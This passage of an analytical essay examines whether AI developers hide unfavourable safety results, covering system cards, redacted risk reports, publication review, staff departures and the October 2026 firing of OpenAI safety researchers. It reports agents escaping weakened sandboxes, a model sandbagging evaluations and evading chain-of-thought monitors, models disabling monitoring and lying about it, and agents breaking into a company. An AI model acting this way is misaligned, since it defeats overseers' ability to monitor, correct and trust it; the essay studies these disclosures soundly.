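Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards on his blog, describes how Anthropic assesses a new model in *Claude Opus 4.6*. One team tests the model for dangerous capabilities, and a second team criticises the first team's conclusions. The case then goes to an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the decision. Somebody can add or remove a caveat at each step, and outsiders see only the final text. Even an outside tester's summary can pass through the company, as METR (2026) disclosed about its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

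Anthropic's periodic risk reports follow somewhat stricter rules. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes them with redactions to protect details such as its training methods and the organisations it works with. In the contents list of the first report, from February 2026, one entry reads only "[Appendix redacted]". Marking a redaction is much better than leaving material out without notice, because readers can ask what is missing. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to oversee the company independently of its shareholders, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the reviewers.

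Research papers are easier to stop than system cards. A system card accompanies a product, so outsiders notice if it doesn't appear. Outsiders aren't waiting for a particular paper, so a manager can delay one unnoticed by asking for another six months of work. Like the investors in Dye's model, readers cannot tell a firm that is hiding bad news from one that has none.

### Bad results that reached the public

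Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, puts several unfavourable results in its executive summary. In tests of the model as an agent, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. It also did worse than its predecessor, Opus 5, in long conversations about surveillance and about influence operations. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic conceded that the model was less well aligned than its more capable recent models. Admitting this risked little revenue, however, because customers put off by it could buy a more expensive Claude model.

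In November 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), which tests whether an agent will leave its sandbox, the closed environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. O'Rahilly and Kaviani gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and put something useful outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases.

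Like the blackmail scenario, this temptation was designed by the testers, so a customer cannot infer from the rate how often an agent will escape in ordinary work. O'Rahilly and Kaviani also reported that, after getting out, recent models behaved badly far less often than earlier ones. Simple precautions cut the rate of reaching outside by up to 96%, which would reduce one case in three to about one in 75. Anthropic could disclose this danger along with a remedy, which made it easier to publish than a danger without one.

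OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This was the main bad result about Astra, and OpenAI had no remedy to offer. OpenAI's staff and automated monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, to catch misbehaviour. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors noticing, and could sometimes get past them during sabotage tasks.

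OpenAI stressed that these results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. It had seen no sign of Astra hiding messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, and in its other tests Astra broke security and safety rules less often than Sol. Even so, the company admitted that one of its main safeguards had weakened in a product it began selling that day. That admission is better evidence against concealment than anything in the Opus 5.5 summary.

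According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's second risk report, covering February to July 2026, disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Outsiders would have struggled to discover this gap. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons of known types as a result. It also raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

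Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of Anthropic, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had revealed a lot of alarming information it did not have to. He thought better of the company afterwards, on the assumption that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Nobody outside the company can check that assumption, and we would expect a long list of admitted mistakes both from a candid company and from one that had left out a single very bad result. But a company intent on hiding its failures would have little reason to mention a gap it had found itself.

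### Softening inside system cards

A developer usually describes the same result more than once, for different readers. In the Astra system card, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In the shorter safety overview, OpenAI wrote only that monitorability "has decreased". It listed this fifth of seven points, after the claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol.

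One figure supporting that claim deserves some caution. In a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour roughly half as often as Sol. If the flagging system relied partly on the chain of thought, a model that reveals less there would be flagged less often even if it behaved no better. OpenAI published both results, but readers have to put them together to see this problem.

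Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also gives a more favorable summary than the card behind it. It reports, among other improvements, that the model has the best scores of any model on Anthropic's main alignment test and is "much less likely than recent models" to act outside its boundaries. These claims are compatible with the low rate of refusing malicious requests, and the announcement refers readers to the card. But customers can't tell from a comparison with earlier models how often the new one oversteps, and many will read the announcement and never open the card.

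Mowshowitz found a clearer case of reframing in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May. Two days earlier, Anthropic had raised the capability threshold at which it considers a model dangerous for creating new biological or chemical weapons. The old threshold covered models that could significantly help people who wanted such weapons. The new one covers only models that can do the work of scarce, world-leading specialists. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic correctly called this a revision in its policy but called it a clarification in the system card.

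In its policy, Anthropic justifies the change by saying that a shortage of expert knowledge is now the main barrier to making new weapons of this kind. Mowshowitz rejected this reasoning because other kinds of help might matter too. Anthropic has since been plainer about the change, listing it in its August *Risk Report* (2026) among the changes to the policy, as an "updated threshold".

Calling the change a "clarification" probably made no difference to the verdict on Opus 4.8, which Anthropic judged no more advanced than its most capable model. The new threshold matters more for later models. Four months later, Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below it, partly because the model's weaknesses limited how well it could substitute for scarce expertise. Someone who had read only that Anthropic had clarified its rules would not know that it was judging Opus 5.5 by an easier standard.

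Some important conclusions no longer depend on tests. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic could not use its usual tests to show that Opus 4.6 fell short of a threshold for automating AI research, so it relied on a survey of its employees. By the time of the card for Opus 5, which he reviews in *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were "fully saturated", meaning that models did too well on them for the scores to measure much. Nobody suppressed a study here, and better tests are hard to build, but a company can choose what to say about its staff's opinions much more freely than it can change a score, and outsiders can't repeat the survey.

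The Opus 5 card also shows how a milder assessment can circulate before a worse one is published. In that card, released in July 2026, Anthropic described the alignment risk as very low, though higher than for its models before Mythos Preview. About three weeks later it published the risk report that changed "very low" to "low". Anthropic may have finished a longer assessment in the meantime, and three weeks is short compared with any case in the earlier sections. But a developer that releases a model every month or two could always have a fuller and less favorable report still in preparation.

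Late model cards have delayed disclosure for longer. In 2025 Google took about three weeks to publish its six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It said that the first release was experimental and that documentation would come when the model was generally available, but many people were already using the model. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a card, although its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a card in August, so for about six weeks it had results that its users did not. California's SB 53 has since required large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, which should make such delays rarer but will do less to prevent vague wording in the reports.

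### Publication review at Google

A dispute at Google in 2020 showed how a company can block a paper by its own staff. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, had written a paper with colleagues at Google and the University of Washington about the dangers of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. The paper covered the models' energy use, the prejudices they pick up from their training text, and how easily people mistake their fluency for understanding. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or take its employees' names off it. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said she would discuss a date for leaving if Google would not meet her conditions. Google told her it accepted her resignation, but she says it fired her.

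Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told staff that the team had submitted the paper for review one day before its deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on reducing the harms it described. Other Google researchers replied that the company had seldom enforced the two-week rule. Reviewers often complain about missing references, and the normal remedy is to add them. Google instead demanded that the authors withdraw the paper or remove the company's name, which is harder to explain as quality control. The paper came out in March 2021, and the dispute made it far better known.

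Quieter editing probably does more to keep findings from readers. In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had added a review for papers on sensitive topics. One such paper was about recommendation systems, which choose what people see next on services such as YouTube. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from the real challenges. The draft had raised concerns that the technology could spread disinformation and lead to political polarisation. The published version instead said it could promote accurate information and fairness, and all references to Google products had been removed. Nobody outside Google would have noticed these changes if Reuters had not obtained the draft and the correspondence.

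In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had tightened its review again. Current and former researchers said that "strategic" papers about generative AI faced a six-month embargo and that they had to persuade several people before publishing. Former staff said the laboratory was most reluctant to release work that would help competitors or make its Gemini model look bad beside rival models. They also alleged that it had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation.

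A person close to the laboratory denied that it blocked papers on security flaws and said it still published hundreds of papers a year. The new rules were meant to keep researchers from spending months on work that the company would never approve. Much of this secrecy is ordinary commercial practice, since a paper on how to train a better model would help competitors. But a comparison that finds Gemini less safe contains no such secret. If the former staff are right, the laboratory held back the kind of result that a customer choosing between models would most want to see.

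### OpenAI's economic research

The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), WIRED reported in December that he wrote in a parting message that his team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. WIRED also reported, citing four anonymous sources, that OpenAI was cautious about publishing bad economic news, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

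The team's place in the company makes the complaint more plausible. Its head, the economist Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, whose job includes protecting OpenAI's political reputation. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* contrasts the complaint with a finding the team did publish, that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That figure may be correct, but it would also help OpenAI sell its products.

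In his message asking staff for solutions as well as research, Jason Kwon argued that people expected OpenAI to "take agency for the outcomes" because it puts AI into the world. This is a reasonable thing to ask of a company, but as a rule for publishing it delays only bad news, since good news needs no solution. If AI puts many people out of work, OpenAI may have no solution to offer.

OpenAI spokesman Rob Friedlander denied that the company suppressed research and said it had expanded the economic team's work. There is some support for this. OpenAI now brings in outside economists part-time to lead their own projects. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, it promises to share its data widely and warns against both overstating immediate disruption and understating the long-run effect on jobs. But more research does not settle the dispute, because the complaint was about which findings were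 released. Settling it would require seeing the findings the team did not publish, and no copy is public.

Others had run into limits before Cunningham. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on readiness for advanced AI, wrote when he left in October 2024 that he found it difficult to publish on every subject he cared about, according to eWeek. He attributed this to the company's high profile and to people reviewing its output from many angles. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had earlier criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI, according to Fortune (2024). By most accounts, Altman worried that the paper would hurt the company while a regulator was investigating it. That worry is understandable, and it would apply to almost any unfavourable paper about a company under investigation.

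### Which findings go missing

Counting published papers gives a rough idea of which subjects developers neglect. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), by Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It found few or none on three subjects, including "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them) and the dangers of many AI systems interacting. Anthropic in particular has since published a good deal on model organisms. A low count doesn't show whether nobody did the research, the company kept it secret for security reasons, or the company suppressed it.

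*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, bears more directly on revenue. It covers 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly focused on testing and aligning models before release. Much less research covered what happens once people use the models, including in health care and finance, or covered persuasive or addictive features, false statements and copyright. Bad results on these subjects would most directly help unhappy customers, regulators and people suing the companies.

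The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a yearly Stanford-led scoring of how much AI companies disclose, gave an average of 40 points out of 100 in December 2025, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had made the criteria harder, which may explain part of the fall. Companies were least open about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people used their models and the effects of that use.

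Drug trials are easier to check, because the FDA has a list of every trial that a company planned. Nobody has such a list for AI developers, so nobody can calculate what share of their bad results they publish. The bad results they publish most readily are ones that researchers find fascinating, such as the blackmail scenario, the weakened sandboxes and Astra's evasion of monitors. These results describe what a model might do under unusual pressure, and none identified a customer who had been harmed.

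OpenAI did publish one set of figures about harm in ordinary use. In October 2025 it estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With around 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. It also put the share of messages showing signs of suicidal thinking at 0.05%, so readers could see both the rate per person and the smaller rate per message. Meta's public reports on bullying had given only the rate per view. OpenAI's figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, and many of these people would have been in distress without it.

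But OpenAI released the figures about two months after the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. In the same announcement, it presented a new model that handled such conversations better. It is hard to say whether OpenAI would have published the figures without the lawsuit. A developer that wanted to show it would disclose findings that could hurt its revenue could publish such figures on a fixed schedule, whether or not they had improved.

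## Whether staff who leave or speak out make secrecy fail

Some of a developer's employees can tell which findings it has left out of its system cards, but outsiders cannot. At Meta, insiders disclosed three of the four known findings within about two and a half years. Safety researchers at AI developers may be even more willing to talk, since many took the job because they feared what the technology might do. Yet departing staff have revealed very few safety results, though they have told the public a great deal about the companies. If insiders' knowledge and willingness to talk were enough to defeat secrecy, departing staff should have exposed several buried results by now.

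### How often staff change employers

California courts refuse to enforce almost all non-compete clauses, the contract terms that stop an employee from joining a competitor. A researcher in San Francisco can leave one developer and immediately join another, as long as she doesn't take documents or trade secrets. British courts are more willing to enforce these clauses. When John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, his non-compete terms prevented him from starting until the following year at the earliest, according to The Insider's *Из Google в Anthropic переходят еще два ключевых исследователя ИИ*, a Russian summary of a Bloomberg report. By then, much of what he knew about DeepMind's models may be out of date.

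SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, estimated staff retention from a database of some 650 million professionals. Of the people who joined Anthropic between 2021 and early 2023, 80% were still there two years later. The figure was 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

Suppose 40 people at a developer know about a bad result. At OpenAI's departure rate, about 13 of them would have left after two years, and at Anthropic's about eight. If each person who left had an independent 5% chance of revealing the result, the chance that at least one did so would be 49% at OpenAI and 34% at Anthropic. If each had a 1% chance, those figures would fall to 12% and 8%. Nobody has measured how likely a former employee is to talk, and in this example that matters more than how many people leave.

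Staff also move mostly toward Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported from the same research that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to one. Movement between companies is therefore a weaker check on Anthropic than on its rivals, because fewer people leave it with information they could disclose. However, the ratios may reflect small numbers of people. Google and Meta are the top sources of recruits for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears on the other's list.

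More recent figures from the data firm Zeki compare how many researchers and advanced engineers each company hires with how many it loses. DeepMind hired about 12 for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). A fast-growing company can have a high ratio even if many people leave, so Anthropic may still be losing dozens of people a year.

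If a researcher who changes employers tells anyone about a fault in her old company's model, she normally tells her new colleagues. They may then test their own model for the same fault, which is useful. But if they find it, their company has much the same reason to keep quiet as her old one.

Friendships and joint projects spread information more widely than job moves do. In 2025 Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang started a paper on reading models' chains of thought, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. All three then joined OpenAI. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Balesni had helped found the evaluation company Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. In July 2026 more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed a letter calling for slower development.

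Employees who organise like this have some power over their companies. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, argues that executives fear losing staff who conclude that they work for "the bad guys" (Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*). That fear may well deter a company from a decision its staff would hate, but it is a much weaker deterrent to hiding a finding that only a few of them have seen.

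### What keeps staff quiet

A developer can use two kinds of contract to restrict what its staff say. Confidentiality agreements cover facts, such as test results, code and model designs, while non-disparagement agreements cover opinions. OpenAI used both until 2024 and has since given up only the non-disparagement agreements.

Employees also have a lot of money at stake. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the agreements staff signed on joining had threatened them with the loss of their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, if the company fired them for "cause". According to InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, breaching confidentiality counted as cause. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* that Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Once its staff can sell their shares freely, the company will have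 less financial leverage over them. A listing also gives short sellers and analysts, who exposed many of the corporate frauds, a reason to examine the company.

Loyalty can influence staff as strongly as money. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Several of the employees most worried about safety apparently did not sign it.

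Employees who leak information also risk being caught. In April 2024 OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. By February 2026 OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that could read internal messages, emails and documents. The team used it to identify employees who had access to information that had leaked to the press, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that helps insiders raise concerns. A leaker is normally hard to pick out from everyone who had access to a document, but software that reads every message can narrow the list to a few people.

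OpenAI has good reason to guard its secrets. On 13 October 2026 the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, whom it accuses of hiding a recording device in an executives' meeting room. According to UA.News' *Працівники OpenAI роками попереджали про прогалини в безпеці*, a Ukrainian summary of an NDTV report, OpenAI staff had warned since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 that anyone with access to its code could see details of projects unrelated to their work. OpenAI responded that it keeps its most sensitive work separate, under strict controls. Tighter controls protect the company from spies but also mean fewer employees will come across a worrying finding, as happened at Meta after Frances Haugen's leak.

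### The exit agreements of 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, risking about $2 million of equity, 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI, citing a post on the online forum LessWrong, says such agreements bound more than 500 former employees for life. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public in May, and says it released all current and former employees from them.

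Kokotajlo's refusal exposed the agreements and ended them. He could then say freely that he had lost confidence in OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. That August he told Fortune (2024) that staff trying to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying teams had a growing say in what was fit to publish. He was directly alleging soft suppression, but he did not identify a paper or a result. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine.

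Seven other people known for their concerns about safety left OpenAI around the same time. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control future AI systems, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then closed the team and moved its work into other groups.

In June, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked AI companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, support open criticism, and not retaliate against employees who warned the public. Five of the seven people who signed by name had left OpenAI, and the four signatories who still worked there stayed anonymous. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record*.

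In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's severance and confidentiality agreements were illegal because they could penalise staff who went to regulators. Republican senator Chuck Grassley asked Altman for proof that the agreements had changed, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). OpenAI answered that its policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency. The same month, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

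A former OpenAI employee forced Microsoft to correct its account of a GPT-4 test. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of the model in Bing in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft at first denied this, then admitted it after the former employee spoke out, according to a letter to Altman from Warren and Trahan, two Democrats in Congress. The disclosure concerned a procedure the companies had skipped rather than a danger they had measured, but it could be checked, and Microsoft could not dismiss it as a difference of opinion.

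### Anonymous sources and public resignations

Over the next two years more insiders spoke to journalists anonymously. AIWI has collected 16 such cases from March 2025 to February 2026, six of them about OpenAI and five about xAI, alongside six older cases in which the insider was named. AIWI reports that every named case led to some change or extra scrutiny at the company. But it chose them from cases that were already public, so they don't show what usually happens to employees who complain. It also did not check its accounts with the companies, and it states as fact that OpenAI suppressed research on the economy, which OpenAI denies.

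In April 2025 insiders said OpenAI had cut safety tests of its main models from months to days, and had sometimes tested an earlier version than the one it released. This is a serious complaint, because accurate results from an earlier version can mislead people about the released one. But the insiders did not say that OpenAI had found a danger and hidden it.

That September, more than 30 current and former data labellers at xAI made the more specific complaint that its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexual material involving children when users asked for it. According to AIWI, xAI made no reports in 2024 to the American centre that collects reports of such material, while other AI companies made 67,000. AIWI also says that xAI's safety staff had raised concerns inside the company and that nobody acted on them. If this is right, staff exposed a harm that the company knew about and had not reported.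 Those who spoke out were data labellers rather than the sought-after researchers whose job moves the industry follows.

Early in 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Around the same time, a researcher resigned over advertising in ChatGPT, writing that it could manipulate users. Both women objected to products that the company had announced or was about to launch, so outsiders could judge the plans themselves.

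The most widely read warning came from Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). He wrote that some people who build AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. He didn't describe any test, incident or report that Anthropic had withheld.

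Coxon, an insider, seems to have resigned in response to a finding that an outside evaluator had already made public. He had called METR's August report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a "holy s—" moment. He has since pledged to give away his equity, which makes it harder to accuse him of seeking attention for money but is not evidence for his forecast.

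### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused", though he too worried that companies might race to build models nobody could monitor. Two days later, OpenAI published its own results showing that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. But OpenAI treats the design of its models as one of its most closely guarded secrets, and within weeks it opened an investigation into the leak.

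OpenAI's security staff called in several employees and asked three of them, Korbak, Balesni and Wang, to unlock their personal phones. Some of the employees had used disappearing messages on the encrypted app Signal to chat with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later, OpenAI fired the three in simultaneous meetings, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report. The *Journal* had first reported the dismissals on 1 October.

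The three had reasons to talk to Greenblatt. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read, and Greenblatt had drafted a proposal with the same aim. Balesni says that he discussed his own version with a board member and a senior executive, and that he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about it.

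| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are ordinary security practice |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed and never shared company secrets |
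| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

Korbak believes that OpenAI fired him for warning that staff were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He said that nobody put a reason for the firing in writing.

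OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). On 9 October its research leaders added that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising concerns and said that it would forgive good-faith mistakes (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

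A spokeswoman later said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She added that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the executive's email in itself. That leaves no publicly stated reason for firing Wang beyond the general charge. Speaking to Fortune, the company alleged a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to the contacts with METR (Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*).

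An employer has good reasons not to publish accusations against people it has fired, and OpenAI says it normally keeps such matters private. But the researchers say the company also refused to tell them what they were accused of sharing and with whom, which privacy cannot explain. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to them directly with specific concerns. However, because the researchers used disappearing messages, evidence that might have cleared them or proved OpenAI right is gone. They may have broken a rule that managers had seldom enforced, in which case both accounts could be mostly true.

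On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking to The Information and said its article had hurt their attempts to reach an agreement between companies. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, and not to make models harder to monitor while it relies on monitoring for safety. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed with these recommendations.

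Balesni later wrote that part of him hoped the whole thing was a badly run investigation by people short of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Wang worried that staff would now be too afraid to tell auditors what was going on, and Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid. The three have an interest in saying so, but the fear is easy to believe. If OpenAI can dismiss the employee it assigned to talk to an auditor without explaining which of his conversations broke the rules, a cautious colleague will say as little as possible to the next auditor.

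Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. Greg Casar of Texas led the letter, which set a deadline of 13 November for answers to its 11 sets of questions (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). Members of Congress cannot force a company to answer a letter. OpenAI did reply to one that Casar sent in August about its security failures, though he called the reply insufficient (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026). No answer to the October letter appears to have become public by late November.

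OpenAI says the three researchers mishandled sensitive information, some of which reached an outside safety expert. The researchers say they shared nothing confidential. Neither side says they told the public about a danger that OpenAI was hiding, so the lawmakers' description of them as "apparent whistleblowers" doesn't quite fit either account.

### Two dozen sources at Anthropic and OpenAI

The dismissals did not stop staff from talking to reporters. The Axios report on unreleased models, Mills's *AI employees sound alarm* (2026), came out on 24 November, less than eight weeks later. Some of its two dozen or more sources worked outside Anthropic and OpenAI, so that number is not a count of employees willing to talk. The sources said both companies had unreleased models much more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely.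 Some thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

The sources described the models' deceptive explanations and also said that the most advanced models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Axios published no rate or log of the deception and did not name a model involved. OpenAI had already disclosed two cases of models disabling monitoring systems during tasks, and in one of them Astra reportedly lied to the user about it. Outsiders therefore knew that such behaviour occurred, but the sources added that people close to the unreleased models considered it a general problem, and that their employers might not be able to solve it.

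This is the most important disclosure by AI staff so far, but it is hard to act on. A regulator who read the article would know that something was wrong with models that only staff can use, but not which tests to ask for. An executive could object that the sources had described the worst examples.

### What came out

The table sorts the main disclosures by what they contained.

| Disclosure | Main content | Did it reveal a safety result that the company was withholding? |
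|---|---|---|
| Leike and Kokotajlo, 2024 | Complaint about process | No |
| Right to Warn letter, June 2024 | Complaint about process | No |
| Complaint to the SEC, July 2024 | Complaint about process | No |
| Former employee on the GPT-4 test in India | Complaint about process | No, but it exposed a test that Microsoft had denied |
| Accounts of hurried testing at OpenAI, 2024 and 2025 | Complaint about process | No |
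| Data workers at xAI, September 2025 | Technical finding | Probably |
| OpenAI's economic research, December 2025 | Complaint about process | Alleged, but the results stayed secret |
| OpenAI safety executive, early 2026 | Objection to a product | No |
| Emails about monitoring at OpenAI, 2026 | Ignored warning | No, but the warning was missing from a reply to Congress |
| The Information on Astra, September 2026 | Technical finding | Partly; OpenAI published the main result two days later |
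| Coxon, September 2026 | General warning | No |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, October 2026 | Complaint about process | No |
| Axios's sources, November 2026 | Technical finding | Perhaps, in general terms |

Three of the 13 contained a technical finding, and only the xAI workers clearly described a harm that the company had not reported. Reuters' story that OpenAI officials had kept quiet about the hijacked German wiki site would be another such case if employees were the source. The list leaves out anything the press did not cover, and some of the classifications are debatable, but changing one or two would not change the pattern.

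Contracts explain much of what former staff choose to disclose. Since OpenAI gave up its non-disparagement terms, its former staff have been free to call the company reckless, but they still can't publish its test results. Most departing researchers will therefore offer opinions, which carry little legal risk, because publishing logs or measurements could get them sued and perhaps cost them their equity.

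Many safety researchers also think AI companies should keep some secrets. Korbak, Balesni and Wang insisted they had never shared confidential information, and Greenblatt said he never gives it to reporters. Someone who believes advanced AI could kill people has a reason not to publish details that would help a rival build it faster. The staff most alarmed by a finding may therefore be unusually careful with it, contrary to what people who expect secrecy to fail tend to assume.

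The small number of hidden results revealed by former employees is only weak evidence that developers hide few. The companies do publish a lot of bad news about their models, and OpenAI's release of the Astra results so soon after the leak also suggests that little is hidden. But Kokotajlo and the economists both alleged that OpenAI was holding back research, and neither could show the public what it contained. A former employee's complaint can become public while the research itself stays hidden.

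The technical findings also did not come mainly from people who had changed jobs. The xAI workers included current staff, and Axios's sources stayed anonymous, presumably because many still had a job to lose. Mobility helps indirectly, because employees who could quickly find another job have less to fear from dismissal. But as far as is publicly known, no move from OpenAI to Anthropic has led to the disclosure of a suppressed safety result.

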